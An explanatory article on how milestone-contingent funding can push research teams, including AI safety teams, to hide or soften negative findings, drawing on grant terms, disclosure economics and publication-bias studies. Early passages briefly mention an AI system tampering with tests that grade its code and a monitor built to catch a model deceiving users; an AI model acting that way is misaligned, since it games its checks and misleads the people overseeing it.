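# Milestone-contingent funding and the suppression of negative safety findings

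## What is milestone-contingent funding, and what is a negative safety finding?

Milestone-contingent funding is money that a funder releases only when the recipient reaches a stated goal or shows progress. Government research agencies, charities and venture capital investors all fund work this way, including work on AI safety. A negative safety finding is evidence that an AI system is unsafe, or that a method for making it safe does not work. The two conflict when a team's next payment depends on favorable results and its experiments have produced a negative finding.

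Suppose six researchers work on alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. They are building a monitor, a program that reads a language model's internal activity and raises an alarm when the model deceives its user. Their funder has promised £400,000 for the first year, and £600,000 for the second if the monitor catches at least 90% of deceptive answers by month twelve. In month eleven it catches 94% on the model the team used to develop it and 58% on a newer model. The agreement does not specify which model counts. The team can report both numbers. It can also report the 94% and leave the newer model for "future work", describe the 58% as preliminary, or delay the write-up until the money has arrived. All six salaries depend on the second payment, and none of these options requires the team to write anything false.

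### How funders tie money to progress

A tranche is one part of a grant or investment that the funder pays in parts. In a typical example from the law firm Foley's guide, *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates*, an investor pays $5 million at closing and another $5 million only if the company reaches a milestone, such as $10 million in annual recurring revenue. Such deals are now common enough that the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2025), the trade body of American venture investors, has added clauses for them to its free model contracts. The lawyer Kapen explains in *Milestone Money* (2025) that the hard part is defining what counts as reaching the milestone. Investors often want the decision to rest on their own reasonable satisfaction, but founders resist this, and the model contracts suggest certification by the company's board or by a third party. A company that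 misses a milestone may still be paid, because the sample terms include partial payment, extensions and a period for renegotiation.

Life-science companies have used tranches the longest because clinical trials provide natural milestones. Cooley's *Record $85.7 Billion Invested; Up Rounds Remain Strong* (2026), a law firm's quarterly survey, found that 29.6% of their deals were tranched in the second quarter of 2026, and Cooley reported 31.7% for the third. These percentages are based on only 27 and 41 deals, respectively.

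A stage gate is a review at which a funder decides whether a project continues. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built one into a £59 million programme on mathematical safety guarantees for AI. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a £14.2 million call for proposals, set a "go/no-go" decision after twelve months, when ARIA would redirect projects where necessary and close those with no viable way forward. ARIA planned to judge one group of software teams at that point on how well they had worked out the requirements for their software, so a team could pass before anyone knew whether the guarantees would hold.

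The money that depends on passing a gate can far exceed what the funder has already spent. The US National Science Foundation's X-Labs programme offers teams up to $1.5 million for a nine-month opening phase (NSF, 2026). Teams selected at the end of that phase receive $10–50 million a year for two to three years, so each team's selection decision determines whether it gets a further $20–150 million.

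Milestone payments are usually smaller and more frequent. NSF defines milestones as "discrete, predefined performance checkpoints" that a team must satisfy and document before the agency pays. Whether a team is paid after a bad result depends on what the checkpoint measures. ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research, tells contractors in *Payable Milestones* (2024) that reaching a milestone does not necessarily mean the technology worked. A contractor that prepared fully for a test should be paid even if the technology then fails. NSF wants its payments to follow outcomes as well as activity, though it also promises to reward significant progress by teams that miss some milestones. If the funder of the invented monitor had tied the £600,000 to running and reporting the test on two models, it would have owed the money whether the score was 58% or 94%.

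Real alignment grants have terms like these. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) leads a fund that, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. Under AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the fund pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they submit milestone reports, and staff check the final report against the agreed outcomes. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) allows the funders to end the grant or ask for part of it back if a team cannot complete its project and has no valid reasons. Papers, code and experiments are all acceptable deliverables, so a careful account of a method that failed could well satisfy the terms, though grantees may not expect it to.

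Funding often depends on progress even when no contract says so. A laboratory on a three-year grant knows that the same funder will read its renewal application. A start-up with eighteen months of cash must persuade somebody to invest before the cash runs out, and a company preparing to list its shares on a stock market must persuade many investors at once. In these cases the recipient has to guess what will count as progress, and may guess wrong. Funders also change course for reasons unrelated to any team's results. ARIA (2025) explained in November that it had stopped a planned phase of the Safeguarded AI programme before choosing the teams, because it now expected advances in frontier AI to supply many of the capabilities by default.

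### Why funders pay this way

Many research projects and start-ups fail. A funder that can stop early loses less money and can afford to back riskier ideas from the start. According to the National Academies, the law governing ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research, requires programme directors to recommend that the agency's director end projects that fail to meet expectations.

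In *Know when to fold ‘em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) used ARPA-E's internal data to study how staff managed projects. They found that staff changed projects often, especially their timelines, and that these changes responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that staff had shortened or cut were also less likely to produce short-term research outputs than other projects that ended up at a similar size. This is consistent with staff identifying weaker projects, although the cuts themselves may also have reduced output. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management can make public research money more productive if the funder also tolerates high risk at the start.

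Milestone-contingent funding works only if the funder learns how a project is going. The people who know most about that are usually the ones whose funding is at stake, which gives them an incentive to hide failure.

### Unsafe systems, failed methods and null results

"Negative" is an ambiguous word for a research result. In medical statistics it often means that a study found no statistically significant effect, and Cochrane, which produces reviews of medical evidence, tells its authors not to label results "positive" or "negative". The label is even more misleading in AI safety, because a study can succeed by uncovering bad news about a system.

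Testers find a system unsafe when they look for a danger and observe it. The danger may be an alignment failure, in which the system pursues something other than what its developers intended, for instance by tampering with the tests that grade its code instead of fixing the code. It may also be a readiness to help a user do harm, which requires different remedies.

A failed safety method is bad news about the remedy. Anyone who planned to rely on the monitor can tell from its 58% detection rate that it would miss about two in five deceptive answers. The rate doesn't show how often the newer model deceives its users.

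A null result is a study's failure to find the effect or danger it was testing for. How reassuring it is depends on how thorough the study was. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation in 10,000. A test of 1,000 conversations will find nothing about 90% of the time (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90), and the company can then truthfully report "no instances found" even though the model is dangerous.

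Some null results are also negative safety findings. If researchers test whether a training method reduces deception and find no effect, the method has failed, provided the test was sensitive enough to detect a useful reduction.

### Who gains from which result

The result that a team would rather not report depends on what its milestone rewards.

| Who does the work | What the milestone rewards | Welcome result | Result the team may want to hide |
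|---|---|---|---|
| Company selling a model | Release, sales, the next investment | No serious danger found | The system is unsafe |
| Team developing a safety method | A method that works | The method passes its test | The method failed |
| Group whose funder pays for demonstrations of danger | A convincing demonstration | The system is unsafe | A null result |
| Evaluator whose client pays for a completed test | A test run and reported in full | Any | None, unless it hopes for repeat business |

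These temptations are not evidence that anyone gave in to them. Most of the literature on companies that sell models argues from the incentive itself. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) concedes to critics that developers have reasons to present their systems favourably and may disclose selectively. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that the incentive to deploy a model may conflict with the judgement that its precautions are sufficient, and recommends third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer that test its models or examine its safety practices.

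*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers' own reporting was weak in areas where negative findings could bring reputational or regulatory trouble, with scores near zero for environmental impact, privacy and labour. But people interviewed for the study also complained that they lacked research staff and that most kinds of social impact had no meaningful tests. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether a developer withheld an unwelcome result or never ran the test.

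The argument about groups that demonstrate dangers is inferred from the same logic. AISI accepts alignment projects on new threats if they can show potential impact or usefulness. A team that spends a year looking for a threat and finds none will have a harder time showing either, even though its null result might be what a regulator needs.

A record can also become lopsided without anyone hiding anything. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which companies fund those scientists from a varied pool whose views and practices suit them, then leave them to work honestly. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are among the backers of the Alignment Project, alongside governments and charities, and each funder may score applications by its own criteria. This arrangement allows for industrial selection, but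 that does not show that it happened.

### Degrees of suppression

Suppression is any choice that keeps a finding from those who would use it. Catalog of Bias' *Reporting biases*, a reference work on errors in health research, defines the problem similarly broadly, saying that people can selectively disclose or withhold information at every point from choosing a topic to publishing results.

Suppression can happen as early as the decision not to test. The invented team could have not tested the newer model at all. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount a similar allegation by four Meta employees, who told the US Congress that the company's lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data about children using virtual-reality headsets, to avoid regulatory concerns.

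A team can also run the test and never write it up. Facebook has published research on a measure against hate speech that appeared to work, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of none it has published on measures that failed or backfired. They think Facebook more likely tried several measures and published the success than succeeded on its first attempt. Their guess is reasonable, but only the company's records could confirm it.

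Selective reporting means publishing some of a study's outcomes, runs or tests and leaving out others because of what they show. The monitor team would be reporting selectively if it published only the 94%. So would a developer that left an embarrassing test out of its system card, the document that reports a model's capabilities and safety tests at release. Publication bias is the same tendency at the level of whole studies, where whether a study is published depends on its result.

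Softening keeps the finding in the document but weakens it. A team can call a failure preliminary, bury it in an appendix, or choose a statistical threshold that the failure doesn't meet. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare Meta's own research on well-being, which counted benefits as significant at a lenient threshold of p < 0.1, with studies of the 2020 US election by Meta and outside collaborators. In one of the election studies, people who left the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. The raw p-value was 0.015, but correcting for the number of comparisons raised it to 0.076, and the researchers reported no significant effect. The correction is good practice, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that Meta's researchers were stricter when looking for harm than when looking for benefit.

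A team can suppress a finding without editing it, by delaying its release. Medical researchers call this time lag bias, which *Reporting bias in medical research* defines as rapid or delayed publication depending on the findings. The monitor team would need to wait only a few weeks, until the second-year money arrived.

In the most extreme case, an employer or funder forbids disclosure. Scientists in technology companies generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. Grants can also restrict publication. AISI decides on such restrictions case by case, and warns that venture-backed projects may face extra considerations about commercial or sensitive information.

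The forms of suppression that look most serious are often the easiest to prove. Someone can leak a written clause that forbids disclosure, or obtain it in court, but a test that nobody ran leaves no evidence.

### Legitimate reasons to withhold

Some findings ought to stay private, at least for a while. Attackers can immediately use published prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, or a description of a security flaw that the developer has not yet fixed. An evaluation of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may include instructions for making one. Research data may identify people who did not consent to being identified. Surprising results are also often mistakes. The monitor's 58% could come from a bug in the code that reads the newer model, so spending a few weeks checking it before publishing is good scientific practice.

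Reasons like these usually justify withholding only particular details, or withholding a finding for a limited time. A team can withhold the details of an attack and still disclose that the safeguard fails. It can also tell the people who can act on a finding before it tells the public. For example, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems while testing models before release, and the developers then addressed them.

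It helps to ask whether the team would have withheld a favorable result on the same grounds, though outsiders can seldom tell. The Meta employees also alleged that the company had deleted and edited evidence of harm to children. Meta replied that any such deletions would have protected the privacy of minors.

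## Why would a team paid by milestones hide a failure?

Economists have a well-known argument that hiding bad news should not work. If everyone knows that a team has a result, they will take silence to mean the result is terrible, so a team with anything better will report it.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing, or something vague, but can't lie, because anyone can open the box after the sale. If the box has no label, buyers should assume it is empty, since a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". By the same logic, buyers should read "at least six" as exactly six, so sellers who understand this state the true number.

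*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal some or all of his data about a product but can't falsify it. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will make a partial report only if it leaves the buyer with an opinion at least as high as the full data would. But a rational buyer's opinions are correct on average. Since they are never too low, they can never be too high either, so the salesman's reports conceal nothing that matters to the buyer.

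Suppose the funder of the invented monitor knows that the team tested it on the newer model, but receives a report with only the 94% from the older one. On this argument, the funder should assume the missing score is bad and withhold the £600,000, so the team would gain nothing by leaving out the 58%.

The argument relies on strong assumptions. The audience must know that the other side has the information and must be able to check what it hears without effort or expense. Explaining the information must also take no effort or expense. Grossman illustrates a difficult explanation with a doctor who would have to put a patient through years of medical school to convey the value of his research on ulcers. A funder without technical staff may be in the patient's position when a team explains why its method failed.

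Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only some of the salesman's data, and finds that the salesman presents the most favorable items. A sceptical buyer therefore assumes that every omitted item is no better than the worst one presented. A funder that reads five of twenty test results should assume the same of the other fifteen, and will be misled if it treats the five as typical.

### When the funder cannot tell whether a test took place

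Milgrom acknowledges that his buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," but funders rarely can. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offers two explanations of why managers withhold news that would move their company's share price. In one, investors have the same problem as funders and can't distinguish a manager who has bad news from one who has no news. They judge silent companies by the average of the two groups, so managers with bad news do better by staying silent.

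Suppose a funder believes there is a 75% chance that a team tested its monitor on a newer model, considers every score from 0 to 100% equally likely, and pays in proportion to the score it expects. Out of 100 such teams, 25 ran no test, and their monitors would have averaged 50%. Another 25 ran the test and scored below 33%, averaging about 17%. If all 50 stay silent, the funder pays each of them for their combined average of 33%. A team that ran the test therefore earns more by reporting its score only if it scored above 33%.

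In general, if p is the probability that the team ran the test, teams hide scores below s/(1+s), where s is the square root of 1−p. At p = 0.96 the cutoff is 17%, and it reaches zero only when the funder is certain that the team ran the test. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* reaches a similar result for companies, which disclose more when investors are more likely to know whether the company has received information. A funder can therefore make hiding less attractive by finding out which tests a team has run, even before learning the results.

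An all-or-nothing milestone removes one of the reasons for candour in this illustration, because a team that scores 58% against a pass mark of 90% gains nothing by showing that it did better than a team with 20%. The team may also prefer to wait, since it can always hope that the next run will look better. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) point out that a manager deciding whether to disclose one piece of news must consider what other news may soon arrive.

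People also seem to be less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested the theory in a laboratory game between people who held information and people who had to act on it. Those with information disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected the other side to react, and these expectations were accurate on average. The other side trusted silence too much unless it received repeated feedback about what had been withheld.

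### Paying for early warnings

If a funder can't infer bad news from silence, it can try to pay the team to report it. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, work out what such a contract should look like. In their model, a team chooses high or low effort, which the funder can't observe. The team then privately learns the project's chance of success, which tends to be higher after high effort, and reports it to the funder, who decides whether to cancel. Both sides care only about their average payoff, and the funder can't pay the team less than some minimum.

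A funder that never cancels projects can get honest forecasts without paying extra for them. It pays only for the final outcome, so a gloomy forecast doesn't affect the team's pay and the team has no reason to hide it. The funder can still use the forecast, for instance by licensing another technology as a backup.

A team that gets only the minimum when its project is canceled will exaggerate the project's prospects, because even a 5% chance of a bonus is better than none. Levitt and Snyder show that the best contract therefore has three levels of pay. The team earns the most if the project succeeds, less if the funder cancels because of the team's own warning, and the least if the team recommended continuing and the project then failed.

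The middle payment, the bonus for a warning, depends on how low the chance of success must be before the funder cancels. Suppose the funder cancels any project with less than a 20% chance and pays a £100,000 bonus for success. The bonus for a warning should then be 20% of the success bonus, or £20,000. A team with a 10% chance of success expects only £10,000 from carrying on, so it gives the warning, while a team with a 50% chance expects £50,000 and continues. The monitor team's contract has no middle payment.

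Paying for warnings weakens a team's incentive to work. Nobody finds out whether a cancelled project would have succeeded, so a lazy team can collect the £20,000 as easily as an unlucky one. To keep teams working, the funder has to increase the bonus for success, and the payment for warnings rises with it. Levitt and Snyder conclude that the funder should let some projects continue even though it expects to lose money on them. For example, if the funder would gain as much from a success as it would lose from a failure, it expects to lose money on any project with less than a 50% chance of success, but the best contract sets the cutoff for cancelling below 50%.

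Such a promise is hard to keep. When a team admits that its project has a 45% chance, the funder will want to cancel after all. Levitt and Snyder find that a funder that can't commit itself in advance may do better not to ask for early warnings, because the damage to effort outweighs the value of the information. They also find that a funder can commit itself by fixing the three payments and letting the team decide whether to cancel. Stage gates such as ARIA's leave that decision to the funder.

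### Claiming progress that has not happened

A team facing a funding decision may not only stay silent about a failure but also make its results look better than they are. In *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, Cornelli and Yosha (2003) study a venture capitalist who finances a company in stages and can abandon it between them. The entrepreneur can reduce the chance that the venture capitalist pulls out by artificially improving the company's short-term results, which Cornelli and Yosha call window dressing. In an earlier working paper, *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (1997), they find that the entrepreneur always manipulates the results if the venture capitalist holds an ordinary mixture of debt and shares.

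Their solution is a convertible security, such as a loan that the investor may exchange for shares. Impressive results then make the investor more likely to convert and take a substantial part of the company from the entrepreneur. With suitable terms, this removes the entrepreneur's gain from window dressing. A charity or government agency that funds alignment research usually has no shares to convert into, so it would need another way to discourage exaggeration.

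Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, study teams that can simply claim to have made progress. They cite a 2006 survey in which 86% of software practitioners said they had encountered false reports, most often in estimates and status updates. That figure doesn't measure how many reports were false.

In Green and Taylor's model, a project needs two breakthroughs. The funder sees the second one, which completes the project, but only the team knows whether the first has happened. Breakthroughs arrive at random, at a constant rate, while the team works. The team can instead divert the money to its own purposes, and then no breakthrough arrives. It gains nothing from success except what the funder pays.

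A single final deadline works badly here. Suppose breakthroughs come once a year on average. A team with one month left has about an 8% chance of making one breakthrough but only a 0.3% chance of making two. A team that still needs both will do better to divert the last month's money than to work for such a small chance of a bonus. The funder would like to drop that team earlier. But if the funder announces that it will stop paying any team without a first breakthrough by a fixed date, teams without one will falsely claim to have made it, then divert the money for the remaining time.

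The funder could instead offer teams that admit they have made no progress severance pay equal to what they would gain by lying. That would produce honest reports, but it would also end projects that might have succeeded. Green and Taylor show that probation is better. At a "soft deadline", the funder asks whether the team has made its first breakthrough. If it has, the team gets a short fixed period to finish. A team that reports no breakthrough keeps its funding, but the funder may end the project at random at any time until the team reports one.

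The risk of termination has to be set precisely, so that a team without a breakthrough gains nothing by claiming one. If teams that report a breakthrough get six months to finish, a team without one should face a risk of about 15% a month, which gives it six months of funding on average if it makes no progress. A team that has made the breakthrough also reports truthfully, because it prefers six guaranteed months to funding that lasts six months only on average.

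Green and Taylor know of no funder that explicitly sets random deadlines, though they note that US research agencies leave the penalties for late reports vague. Random termination also requires a funder to follow through. In later work by Feng, Westerfield and colleagues, a funder that can't commit to deciding at random after a setback gives the contractor more time instead.

A more important limit for safety research is that Green and Taylor's model assumes everyone knows from the start that the project is sound, so the only bad news a team can have is that it is late. The monitor team, however, has learned that its method may not work at all, and more time may not help.

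### Rewarding early failure

Funding terms also influence which methods a team tries. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a team that works for two periods. In each period, the team can shirk, use a conventional method with a known chance of success, or try a new method whose chance is unknown. The new method looks worse at first, but one success would make it look better than the conventional one. The funder sees whether the team succeeds in each period but not which method it used.

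Suppose the conventional method succeeds 60% of the time. The new method has a 45% chance of always working, and otherwise it never works. A team that tries the new method first, and goes back to the conventional one if it fails, can expect 1.23 successes over two periods (0.45 + 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.6). A team that never experiments can expect 1.20. But the experimenting team fails in the first period 55% of the time, compared with 40% for the conventional team. A funder that drops teams after an early failure gives them a reason to avoid the better strategy.

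Manso finds that a contract meant to encourage experiments should pay nothing for early success and reward later success, even if it follows a failure. Sometimes it should also pay for early failure. In the example, early failure is 1.375 times as likely if the team experiments as it is with the conventional method (55% against 40%), while two successes in a row are only 1.25 times as likely (45% against 36%). Early failure is therefore stronger evidence that the team experimented. When the conventional method is tempting, rewarding early failure can be the cheapest way to encourage experiments. A team could fail deliberately to collect the money, but it would give up the reward for two successes.

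These rewards depend on a long-term commitment. Manso shows that a series of short contracts can't motivate experiments as cheaply, and sometimes can't motivate them at all. Threatening to end the project discourages both shirking and experimenting. Annual tranches with a review after each one may therefore steer teams toward projects that are unlikely to fail, even if every report is honest.

In Manso's model, the funder sees every outcome, so a team can't hide a failure. The model is still relevant to suppression, because a team that expects punishment for failing may choose work that can't fail visibly. Laboratory experiments have since supported the idea of paying for early failure, which would also reduce what a team gains by hiding a failure.

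### How much checking does honesty require?

The models leave open how likely a funder must be to discover a hidden failure before paying for bad news can work. A simple example, with invented amounts in any unit of money, gives an answer.

A team receives M = 10 if it succeeds. If it fails, it can admit the failure and receive a payment b, or hide it and claim the 10. The funder discovers a hidden failure with probability q. In that case the team doesn't get the 10 and also loses L = 15, through repayment, legal costs or damage to its reputation. Working hard costs the team c = 2 and raises its chance of success by 30 percentage points. The funder can't see how hard the team works.

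A team that hides a failure receives the milestone payment M if it isn't caught and loses L if it is. If the chance of being caught is q, hiding the failure is worth (1−q)M − qL on average. With M = 10, L = 15 and q = 0.2, this is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5, so the team will report the failure only if its payoff for doing so, b, is at least 5.

If the funder sets b too high, the team has too little reason to work hard. For an honest team, hard work raises the payment from b to 10 in an extra 30% of cases, so it is worth 0.3 × (10 − b). This must be at least 2 for the team to make the effort, so b can't exceed 3.33. At q = 0.2, no payment satisfies both requirements. At q = 0.3, hiding is worth 2.5, so any payment between 2.5 and 3.33 satisfies both.

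| Chance of exposure (q) | Value of hiding a failure | Payments for bad news that secure honesty and effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.50 | None |
| 0.20 | 5.00 | None |
| 0.267 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.30 | 2.50 | 2.50 to 3.33 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 to 3.33 |

In general, a suitable payment exists only if the minimum for honesty is no higher than the maximum for effort:

(1−q)M − qL ≤ M − c/0.3

which simplifies to

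q(M + L) ≥ c/0.3.

The left side is how much more a real success is worth to the team than a faked one. A real success brings M for certain, while a faked one carries a probability q of losing M and also paying L. The right side is the difference in pay between success and failure needed to make hard work worthwhile. With these numbers, q must be at least 0.267 for the condition to hold.

Below that level, the team stops working hard as well as hiding its failures. At q = 0.2, a team that plans to hide any failure gets 10 if it succeeds and 5 on average if it fails. Hard work then gains it only 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, less than the cost of 2. So even a funder that cares only about getting good work has a reason to check for hidden failures.

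The funder could also leave q at 0.2 and raise the penalty L from 15 to 23.3. But small research groups and start-ups often can't pay large penalties, and the threat won't deter them if everyone knows this. The funder could instead raise the prize, since a team caught hiding a failure has more to lose when the prize is larger. To meet the condition this way, the funder would have to raise M to 18.3 and the payment for an admitted failure to 11.7, which is more than it originally offered for success.

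Penalties also change how people interpret silence. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) models companies that can be sued for failing to disclose bad news, and finds that this risk leads them to announce good news less often. If companies usually admit their problems, investors can take silence as a good sign. That trust benefits a company that hides a problem despite the penalty.

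### Reputation and repeated dealings

The penalty is larger for anyone who expects to need a good reputation later. If a funder catches a scientist hiding a failure, the scientist may never get another grant, and losing future grants could cost far more than losing the current one. A start-up about to run out of money has little reputation left to protect, so L is lowest when the start-up is most tempted to hide a failure.

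Admitting a failure can also hurt the team's reputation, if people take it as a sign of incompetence. Suppose the team counts this damage as a loss of 2. At q = 0.3, the funder can still get honest reports, but must pay between 4.5 and 5.33 for bad news instead of between 2.5 and 3.33. The smallest workable q is still 0.267, because the damage makes failure less attractive and so increases the incentive to work by the same amount.

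Repeat funding can encourage or discourage honesty, depending on how the funder treats teams that admit failure. Suppose a successful team also gets a second grant worth 10 to it, but a team that admits a failure or is caught hiding one does not. The prize is now effectively 20. At q = 0.3, hiding a failure is worth 0.7 × 20 − 4.5 = 9.5, so the funder has to pay at least 9.5 for honesty. If the funder also gives the second grant to teams that report a failure, its value of 10 is enough to make them honest and is below the 13.33 at which they would stop working hard. The funder can therefore reward honest reporting through renewals, without a special clause in the contract.

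This only works if teams trust the funder. A funder with many grantees can earn that trust by visibly renewing the grants of teams that report failures honestly, and Manso notes that reputation can replace an explicit long-term contract. One publicized cancellation after a candid report could destroy that trust. Changing the terms later is also a problem. Levitt and Snyder find that if the two sides can renegotiate, the funder may give up on getting early warnings.

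### Staff who care about safety

Many people who work on AI safety chose the field because they worry about the harm AI could do, but the models mostly leave out such motives. Adding them to the example makes honesty easier to secure, and a modest reluctance to hide failures can make up for weak checks. If hiding a failure troubles the team as much as losing 1.67 would, then at q = 0.2 the value of hiding drops from 5 to 3.33, and a payment of 3.33 secures both honesty and effort.

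Reporting bad news can also help those who report it. *Voluntary Disclosures and Analyst Feedback* shows that managers who care about their company's long-term performance as well as its share price may publish a grim outlook, even though the share price will fall, because analysts' responses help them make better decisions. A safety team might likewise publish a failure in the hope that someone will find the cause.

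Caring about safety doesn't always lead people to disclose a failure. Researchers who believe their project is the best hope of preventing a disaster may think keeping the funding matters more than reporting one bad test. The people who care most also may not decide what the organisation publishes. An engineer who wants to report the 58% can't do so alone if the director, who answers to the funder, has to approve the release.

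### Harm that falls on outsiders

In the models of Levitt and Snyder, Green and Taylor, and Manso, the funder or the team bears the losses from a failed project, so the funder has good reason to pay for honest reports. That incentive can be far too weak when an unsafe AI system harms people outside the grant or investment.

Suppose raising q from 0.2 to 0.3 would cost the funder 4, and honest reports would save the funder 3 and the public 50. The funder won't pay for the extra checks, although they are worth far more than they cost. An investor may be better off not knowing about a negative safety finding that would delay a product launch. The investor and the team then both gain from silence, so a contract between them won't fix the problem.

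Levitt and Snyder describe something similar in police departments, where patrol officers have wide discretion and face severe punishment when problems come to light. Bad news therefore rarely reaches their superiors, and a police chief or mayor may gain little from hearing it. Levitt and Snyder argue that organisations whose leaders gain little from early warnings won't be designed to produce them.

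They also suggest that exposing people to a risk can make them honest about it. Passengers can trust a pilot to report a fault in the aircraft because the pilot is on board too. If they doubted the mechanic, the airline could send the mechanic on the flight as well. An AI developer's staff bear some of the risk from a catastrophic system, but so does everyone else, while only the company and its employees benefit from the next milestone payment.

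## How often do negative results go missing in research, and does funding cause it?

To count missing results, researchers need a list of studies made before the results were known, and must then trace what happened to each one. Such lists are rare. Two that have proved especially useful are the archive of a US programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists and the files of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines.

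### Survey experiments that nobody wrote up

The National Science Foundation funds Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a survey programme. Researchers propose experiments to run inside a survey, such as changing a question's wording for some respondents. Other scholars review the proposals, and TESS runs the best ones on a representative sample of American adults.

In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) searched for papers from the 249 experiments that TESS ran between 2002 and 2012. They found no trace of more than 100 experiments, so they emailed the researchers who had designed them. In total, they learned the results of 221 experiments and what had happened to them. About 41% had strong results, meaning that the data supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses. Another 22% had null results, with most or all of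 the hypotheses unsupported, and the rest had mixed results.

Roughly 60% of the strong results and half of the mixed ones were published, compared with 20% of the null results. The researchers had never written up 65% of the null results.

Poor study quality is unlikely to explain the gap. Every experiment had passed a competitive review, and TESS required samples large enough to detect the effects the researchers expected. One survey company ran nearly all the experiments. Null results were also less likely to be written up when Franco and colleagues compared researchers from the same discipline and period who had similar publication records.

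Survey experiments are only a small part of social science. Franco and colleagues argue that the problem is probably at least as bad elsewhere, because researchers who have worked to win a place on TESS have more reason than most to publish whatever they find. That is plausible, but they can't test it with their data.

A later study, *Knowledge Production Processes* (Moniz, Druckman and Freese, 2023), found an improvement. The researchers surveyed everyone who had applied to TESS between October 2012 and January 2018, including those it turned down. They received answers about 544 of 794 proposals, of which TESS had funded 107. The table compares funded experiments in the two periods and leaves out the mixed results from the first period.

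| Period of the experiments | Result | Never written up | Written up but not published | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2012 | Strong | About 5% | About 33% | 62% |
| 2002–2012 | Null | 65% | About 14% | 21% |
| 2012–2018 | Significant | 8% | 16% | 75% |
| 2012–2018 | Not significant | 28% | 26% | 46% |

The share of null results that nobody wrote up fell by more than half. The journal version, *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (2025), also reports a substantial decline. Moniz and colleagues credit the open science movement and suspect that publicity around the first study helped.

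The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. The later survey had no "mixed" category. It asked whether the test of the main hypothesis had produced a statistically significant result, one that would rarely arise by chance if there were no effect. Some experiments that Franco and colleagues would have called mixed therefore appear in the later rows as successes or failures. People who have withheld a result may also be less willing to answer a survey about it, although a check on a small sample of those who didn't reply gave matching results.

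TESS doesn't use milestone-contingent funding. Its researchers have no later payment to lose when they see a result, because TESS has already run the experiment. Even so, most null results in the first period were not written up. If milestone-funded teams published only a fifth of their failures, the milestones would therefore not necessarily be the cause.

### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files

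Before a company can sell a drug in the United States, it must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application, stating in advance which outcome will count and how it will analyse the data. It must then report the results by those methods and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyse. The agency therefore sees failures that may never appear in a journal.

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials, covering 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients, with what journals had published. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 did not appear in journals, 11 appeared in articles that Turner and colleagues thought presented them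 as positive, and three were reported as not positive.

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have counted 48 successes, or 94%. The FDA's files put the success rate at 51%.

The 11 failed trials that were published as successes are examples of selective reporting. Each found no significant benefit on the outcome that the company had named in advance. Nine of the articles omitted that result, and the other two gave it less prominence than a more favorable one. Because all 11 trials were published, a count of unpublished trials would not include them.

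The missing results made the drugs look better than they were, although the drugs did outperform placebo. Across all the FDA's data, patients on the drugs improved by 0.31 standard deviations more than patients on placebo. In the journals, the difference was 0.41, about a third larger.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Of the 30 trials, 15 were positive, and journals published all of them accurately. Journals published seven of the 15 negative trials (47%) as negative, up from 11% for the older drugs. The 11% is based on 4 of 37 older trials, whereas the original paper had 3 of 36.

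Six of the other eight trials were never published, and five of those six tested the same drug, vilazodone. The remaining two were published in one article that pooled their data and reported a significant benefit. Pooling alone does not explain the significant benefit, because when Turner and colleagues combined the two results on file at the FDA, the benefit was small and not significant (p = 0.27). The article had replaced the planned method for handling patients who dropped out.

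In the years between the two groups of drugs, medical journals began to require companies to register trials in advance, and a 2007 US law required it for many trials. Turner and colleagues think it reasonable to credit these rules with much of the improvement, but add that lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants might have caused it anyway. The newer trials were also about three times as large. Only 15 of them were negative, so a few decisions by one company could have changed the percentage considerably.

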